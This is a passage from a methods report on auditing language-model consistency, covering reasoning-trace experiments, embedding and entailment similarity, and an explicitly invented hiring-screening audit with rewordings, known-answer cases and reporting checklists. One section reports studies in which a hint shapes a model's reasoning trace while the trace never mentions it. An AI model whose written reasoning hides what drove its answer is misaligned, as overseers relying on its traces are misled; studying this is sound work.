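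The researchers had also excluded traces for problems the model could solve without reasoning, and traces that raised its confidence only a little. The experiment therefore shows where a useful trace matters, but not how many traces are useful.

#### Moving a trace to another prompt

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reasoning trace can influence the answer while omitting what influenced the trace. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points across 100 runs. For each question, they selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

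They then removed the hint from the prompt, supplied the first sentence of the trace and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they supplied more of the trace, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small choices in the trace. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

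In these runs the answer depended on the trace, but agreement between traces would still have been poor evidence that the answer was correct. The hint could have influenced all the traces even if their wording and steps differed, and voting cannot remove an error they share.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences into a model's trace usually changed its decision less than inserting sentences the model had written itself in the same context. The model often ignored or overwrote text that did not fit. A test that edits a trace can therefore understate how much the trace matters.

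#### What the experiments have in common

The results suggest that a model relies on its trace most when it cannot answer without one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two other studies with the same finding. Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues also fits this finding. They trained models on solutions taken from unrelated problems, and these models solved 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, although every trace they wrote was invalid. A model trained to give only the answer solved 88%, so the irrelevant traces did not improve accuracy. On problems that needed all 15 operations, accuracy was about 20% after training on irrelevant traces and 25% after training on answers alone, compared with 99% after training on valid solutions.

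A useful trace does not have to be readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions in which they had scrambled about the first fifth of the text. This model was as accurate as the one trained on clean solutions, though none of its traces passed the check.

Researchers disagree about what determines how early a model settles on an answer. Boppana and colleagues emphasise how difficult the problem is, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. Training can also change this. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) withheld the reward from responses that continued to reason at length after the model had settled. This reduced such reasoning by 11% to 100%, depending on the task and model, without lowering accuracy.

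Agreement between several solutions to a hard competition problem is therefore more informative to an auditor than agreement on a question the model can answer from memory. The same may apply outside mathematics, since written reasons sometimes affect decisions. When Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, sentences describing the applicant as overqualified made a rejection more likely.

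### When users see only a summary

Some providers give users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the trace itself, so an auditor who compares summaries is measuring the summarising as well as the reasoning. Two summaries can differ even when the traces contain the same argument, or match because they leave out the step where the traces diverged. The kind of text returned varies between providers and can change with a new model, so the auditor should check the current documentation and record which kind the service returned.

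Most of the experiments described here also cannot be run on models whose traces are hidden. The teams led by Boppana, Scalena and Macar used open-weight models, which let them stop a trace at any sentence and continue from there. Outside investigators can sometimes see the raw versions of hidden traces. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the raw traces of a large group of agents after the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident.

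### Measuring similarity with embeddings

An auditor who has the traces still needs a way to compare them. Shergadwala grouped short extracts from the judges' justifications, but most studies compare longer texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated texts.

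*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* reports similarity scores over 0.95 for five reasoning styles. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the researchers rescaled each cosine by adding 1 and dividing by 2. On this scale, unrelated texts score about 0.5, and 0.95 corresponds to a cosine of 0.90. The researchers also compared whole responses rather than reasoning traces.

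GPT-5 even appeared more consistent across the five styles (0.962) than over 30 runs of an identical prompt (0.932). The likely reason is that the researchers averaged the 30 embeddings for each style before comparing the styles, which removes most of the variation between runs. The score of 0.932 corresponds to a cosine of 0.864 between individual responses. If the style had made no difference, the cosine between two averages of 30 responses would be about

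$$\frac{0.864}{(1 + 29 \times 0.864)/30} \approx 0.995$$

or 0.997 after rescaling. The reported 0.962 is lower than this, so the style probably did change the content of the responses somewhat.

Embeddings can place contradictory claims close together because models learn them largely from the contexts in which words and sentences appear. "The fee applies once" and "the fee applies to each person" concern the same subject, use similar words and would appear in similar texts, so their embeddings are likely to be close even though the claims lead to totals of $50 and $90. The problem is worse for longer responses. If a response's embedding is the equally weighted average of the embeddings of ten unrelated claims, replacing one claim with another unrelated claim lowers the cosine only to 0.9, or 0.95 after rescaling. A contradictory claim on the same subject would usually lower it less.

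In the main analysis of GPT-5 and Gemini, the researchers deleted common English words before calculating the embeddings. Lists of such words often include "no" and "not", so this step can erase the difference between a claim and its denial. The researchers also ran the analysis with these words left in.

Siebers and Frantz (2026), in *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, treat cosine similarity as only a rough sign that two texts cover the same topic. They had four models answer 44 questions about a published simulation study. The average cosine between answers from different models was 0.666 for questions asking for a description and 0.474 for those asking for a reason. Repeated runs of DeepSeek showed a similar drop of 0.199. A single average over both kinds of question would not show how much more the explanations varied.

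### Comparing traces claim by claim

Shukla and colleagues propose comparing traces by entailment instead. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each trace into separate claims and standardise the numbers, units and variable names.
2. Use a language model trained to recognise entailment to estimate the probability that one claim entails another, in both directions.
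3. Match the claims of two traces in order, at the lowest total distance.
4. Average the distance over all pairs of traces that end in the most common answer, and subtract the result from 1.

The distance between claims $c$ and $c'$ is

$$d(c,c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\right]$$

Two paraphrases entail each other, so their distance is close to 0. "The fee is $10" and "the fee is $2" do not entail each other, so their distance is close to 1. An unmatched claim counts as 1, and the total distance is divided by the number of claims in the longer trace.

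Each derivation in the ticket problem has three claims, and any two derivations share only the last. The distance between any pair is therefore about 2/3, and the stability score is about 0.33. The method gives the same distance between the two valid derivations as between a valid one and the one with cancelling errors. Claims that contradict each other and claims that merely differ both have low entailment probabilities, so the formula does not distinguish them. An auditor who wants to find conflicts also needs to estimate the probability of contradiction. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) checks for contradictions, but between the steps of a single trace.

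Shukla and colleagues accept that two different proofs can support the same answer. Their full measure, the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, combines stability with three other components: whether each step is valid, how well the answers agree, and whether the trace supports the answer and the answer changes when a key step does. The components are weighted and multiplied together, so one very low component pulls the whole score down. The third derivation's invalid steps should therefore lower the score, but harmless variety lowers it too. With equal weights and perfect marks on the other three components, comparing only the two valid derivations would give about 76 out of 100.

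The score has no experimental support yet. Shukla and colleagues plan to test it on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem and 2,400 responses marked by human experts, but they have published neither pilot nor confirmatory results. They estimate that the full procedure would use 12 to 25 times as many tokens as answering the question.

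## A worked audit that can detect output collapse

An auditor can find much of what repeated runs miss by changing the prompt and the case, even without a proven way to score reasoning. The company and results in the audit below are invented.

The company uses a language model to screen applications for a bookkeeping job that requires three years' experience, a bookkeeping certificate and familiarity with payroll software. For each application, the model writes two sentences of reasons and then "invite" or "reject". It runs at a temperature of 1. The auditor starts with one applicant, who meets all three requirements but has an eleven-month gap in employment, which the requirements do not mention.

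### From one wording to ten

The auditor runs the company's prompt 100 times and gets "invite" every time. The formula for identical answers gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the rejection rate. This bound applies only to the company's own wording.

The auditor then writes nine other wordings. Some tell the model to invite applicants who meet the requirements, and others to screen out those who do not. A recruiter who has not seen any verdicts confirms that all ten ask for the same decision. The auditor runs each new wording 100 times as well.

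| Wordings | Runs | "Invite" | "Reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including the company's | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Two | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The agreement rate is 100% for every wording, but two of the ten wordings reverse the verdict, so the reversal rate is 20%. The uncertainty in that rate depends on what the auditor treats as the sample. If the 1,000 runs count as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 23%. If the ten wordings are the sample, the interval is about 3% to 56%.

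The wider interval is the right one for a claim about rewordings in general, because the first run of each wording showed its verdict and the other 990 runs only repeated it. Even the wider interval assumes that the ten wordings resemble a random sample of the wordings people might use, which is doubtful if one person wrote nearly all of them.

### Effective sample size

Suppose an auditor tests $m$ wordings with $n$ runs each, and scores a run as 1 if it reverses the original verdict and 0 otherwise. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score, and $\rho$ the share of that variance that comes from differences between wordings. The variance of the overall reversal rate is

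$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

More runs per wording shrink only the second term in the round brackets. More wordings shrink both. Since $mn$ independent runs would have a variance of $\sigma^2/mn$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mn}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For ten wordings with 100 runs each, it falls quickly as $\rho$ rises:

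| ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 |

When every run of a wording agrees, as in this audit, $\rho$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $mn/n = m$.

The same reasoning applies to published studies. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) tested how the wording of a false correction affects whether a model accepts it. The study collected 3,900 responses but used only 12 independently written templates and a standard one. For a conclusion about wording in general, the effective sample size is closer to 12 than to 3,900.

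### Dividing a budget between wordings and repeats

If new wordings cost nothing to write, an auditor with 1,000 runs should use 1,000 wordings once each, which gives an effective sample size of 1,000 whatever the value of $\rho$. In practice, someone has to write each wording and check that its meaning has not changed. If this costs $c_w$ per wording and each run costs $c_r$, the best number of runs per wording is about

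$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

with a minimum of one. Suppose a wording costs $2 and a run costs 2 cents, so that ten wordings with 100 runs each cost $40. The table shows how to spend the same $40 more efficiently.

| ρ | Runs per wording | Wordings | Effective sample size | With 10 wordings and 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 15 | 115 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 33 | 20 |
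| 0.9 | 3 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 19 | 10 |

The auditor does not know $\rho$ in advance but can estimate it from a pilot, for example ten wordings with five runs each. Repeated runs are needed because, with only one run per wording, the auditor cannot distinguish a wording that always reverses the verdict from one that does so occasionally. In this audit the pilot would show no variation within any wording, so the remaining runs should go to new wordings. Precision still improves slowly. If eight of 40 wordings reversed the verdict, the interval would be about 9% to 36%.

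All of these figures concern one applicant. A claim about applicants in general also requires many applications, and 100 runs on one application provide almost no evidence for it.

### How much rewording matters in practice

In some systems, nearly all the variation comes from wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the same instruction. Squaring these figures gives a rough $\rho$ of 0.97. At the costs above, an auditor should use about two runs per wording.

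In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend products such as customer-management software. When they repeated the same prompt, the lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.50 to 0.61. When they made cosmetic changes to the wording, such as "top" for "best", the overlap was only 0.288 (95% interval 0.215 to 0.361, calculated by resampling whole groups of related prompts). They measured repeats and rewordings on separate sets of prompts, so part of the gap may come from differences in the products. They also work for a vendor, Unusual, and criticise commercial tools that track how often models recommend a brand.

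Other tasks are less sensitive to rewording. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a model to label how exposed 1,000 job tasks are to automation. Three rewordings of the prompt left between 84.3% and 88.7% of the yes/no labels unchanged. On the full scale, 96% to 98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original rating, which suggests that rewording mostly moved borderline cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models dilemmas such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Paraphrasing 262 prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the animal or person first, though other rewordings might still have an effect, according to the study.

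A rewording can also disrupt the format of the answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) wrote five variants of each of 150 queries and gave them to five small models at temperature zero. When a query asked for a bare label or choice, only about 22% of the responses to its variants contained the correct label. The researchers report that the other 78% or so were not among the permitted answers and were often conversational prose. They use "collapse" to mean this loss of format, not convergence on one answer. A program that counts only exact matches could discard such responses or mistake them for changed verdicts, so an auditor should count responses the program can't parse separately and read some of them.

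An employer can keep the wording of its own prompt the same, but it can't control how applicants write. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote synthetic CVs without changing the qualifications, for example by polishing the prose or scrambling the layout. Six set-ups of small open-weight models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons changed. This overstates how often the preferred candidate changed, because a move from a tie to a slight preference also counts. But even for the most accurate model, which ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, 29.6% of the comparisons changed.

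Average accuracy can hide such changes. Rabanser and colleagues also gave their agents five paraphrases of each task and found large differences in sensitivity between models. Their score divides accuracy on the paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, so an agent still gets a perfect score if the paraphrases make it fail some tasks it had solved and solve an equal number it had failed.

### Testing the verdict and its reasons

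Since reversing the options changed GPT-3.5's political label, the auditor swaps the order of "invite" and "reject" in all ten prompts and runs each five times. No verdict changes, so option order does not explain the two reversals.

Order can matter even more when a model compares applicants directly. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on 210 synthetic CVs for 14 jobs. All four chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

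#### Coding the reasons

Two people read ten stored responses from each wording and record the main reason given in each response. Among the 80 invitations, 46 cite experience, 24 the certificate and 10 the payroll software. All 20 rejections cite the employment gap.

These counts show that the reasons given for the invitations vary and the reason given for the rejections is irrelevant, but the written reason may not have caused the verdict. The auditor therefore removes the gap from the application and runs the two wordings that led to rejections ten times each. All 20 verdicts change to "invite", which is good evidence that the gap caused the rejections. Similar tests could change the applicant's name or the layout of the CV.

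#### Changing a fact that should matter

The auditor next removes the certificate, which should change the answer from "invite" to "reject". The company's own prompt still produces "invite" in all ten runs. The 100 matching invitations were therefore poor evidence that the model had checked the requirements.

Roy and colleagues found a similar failure in a real model. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Yet the model shortlisted every version of the CV in all 20 runs. Scores can show a change that doesn't appear in yes/no verdicts, although the auditor would still need to decide where to set the pass mark.

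An auditor can also ask about each requirement separately, but this does not guarantee an accurate check. When Roy and colleagues asked the models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, the models detected 26% to 87% of missing requirements.

#### Using cases with known answers

One altered CV could be an exception, so the auditor writes 20 applications that meet every requirement and 20 that each lack one. The auditor runs the company's prompt five times on each application, and all five verdicts agree for all 40. The model invites all 20 qualified applicants and 15 of the 20 unqualified ones. The agreement rate is 100%, but the verdict is correct for only 25 of the 40 applications. The rate of wrong invitations among unqualified applicants is 75%. Its confidence interval is wide, about 51% to 91%, because the sample is 20 unqualified applications rather than 100 runs.

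Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, developed a way to create many pairs of CVs with a known right answer. They start with a CV that meets exactly the stated requirements, then remove required qualifications or add preferred ones. These edits determine which candidate is better, so the researchers do not have to treat past human decisions as correct. They also create equally qualified pairs that differ only in irrelevant details, where a model should decline to choose if it is allowed to. When one candidate was more qualified, Claude Sonnet 4 chose that candidate in 96% of pairs. Three versions of the prompt gave similar results, so wording does not always matter much. The method works only where one candidate is clearly better, and it is of little use for judging trade-offs such as more experience against a better qualification.

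#### Reading token probabilities

Some providers return the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written next. If a prompt asked only for a verdict, one response could show that "reject" had a 0.2% probability. At that probability, "reject" would not appear in any of 100 runs about 82% of the time.

The company's model writes its reasons first, so the probability of the verdict reflects only the reasons in that run. After writing that an applicant meets every requirement, the model may give "invite" a probability of 99.9%, even if other reasons would have led to a rejection. Averaging over many runs helps, but it does not reveal confident errors, and each wording needs its own estimate.

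#### What each check costs and misses

| Check | What it detects | Cost in this audit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings | Verdicts that depend on phrasing | $2 per wording, plus runs | Errors that every wording produces |
| Reordered options | Verdicts that follow an option's position | 50 runs | Other effects of wording |
| Coded reasons | Varied, false or irrelevant reasons | Two people reading 100 responses | Causes the model did not write down |
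| Change to an irrelevant fact | Reliance on something that should not matter | 20 runs | Facts nobody thought to change |
| Change to a required fact | Verdicts that ignore a requirement | 10 runs | Failures on other requirements |
| Cases with known answers | Stable but wrong verdicts | 40 applications and 200 runs | Errors on borderline applications |
| Token probabilities | Near ties and rare verdicts | No extra runs, if available | Confident errors |

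### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled responses differ in meaning. A second model usually groups the responses by checking whether they entail one another. If $p(c)$ is the share of responses in group $c$, the semantic entropy in bits is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

A high value is a warning that the model may be guessing. Unlike a count of identical texts, it ignores harmless differences in phrasing.

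The entropy depends on which responses the auditor pools and what counts as the same meaning. If the auditor groups responses by verdict, the 100 runs of each wording, including the company's prompt, have an entropy of 0. Pooling all ten wordings gives 0.72 bits. If the auditor groups the 80 coded invitations by their main reason, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, even though all 80 have the same verdict.

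Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. The verdicts on the 15 unqualified applicants whom the model invited in every run have an entropy of 0, as do the verdicts on the 20 qualified ones. Pooling the answers to several wordings of the prompt would help if some wordings led to the correct verdict. If they all led to the same error, only a known answer or an independent check would reveal it.

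### What official guidance asks for

The most relevant guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments that includes the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It advises evaluators to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget, test under realistic conditions, and compare automated scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises those who refine a prompt to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Such a record is useful, but it does not test whether a verdict stays the same when the prompt is reworded. The document mainly covers tests of what models can do, so an audit of hiring decisions only partly fits its scope.

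The network based its design principles on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents as directly relevant to the draft. A separate NIST statistical report, AI 800-3, recommends regression models that separate the sources of variation in test results. An auditor could use one to estimate how much variation comes from applications, wordings and repeats.

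The EU AI Act treats systems that screen job applications as high-risk. Once the duties for such systems apply, Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. It does not specify how many repeats or wordings to test. Article 12 requires automatic logs of events, but neither article requires a record of the model's written reasons. An employer might present 100 matching verdicts as evidence of consistency even though its model would invite most unqualified applicants.

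An EU code of practice requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### What a report should state

Even a well-documented audit can be impossible to repeat if the provider changes the model. *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026) describes a model whose behaviour changed during the study although its name, the code and the prompts stayed the same. The average output shrank from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs were empty because the model had used up its token limit on reasoning. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* includes a separate test of whether its own study could still run ten weeks later.

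An audit report should therefore state:

- the model's exact name and version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the token limit
- the full text of every prompt, who wrote the wordings and who checked that they were equivalent
- the number of applications, wordings and runs per wording, as separate figures
- the agreement rate within each wording and the share of wordings that reversed the verdict
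- the confidence interval, and whether it treats runs, wordings or applications as the sample
- the number of missing or unreadable answers
- the error rate on cases with known answers
- how the auditor coded the reasons, and whether changing a cited fact changed the verdict
- where to find the saved responses, including the reasons
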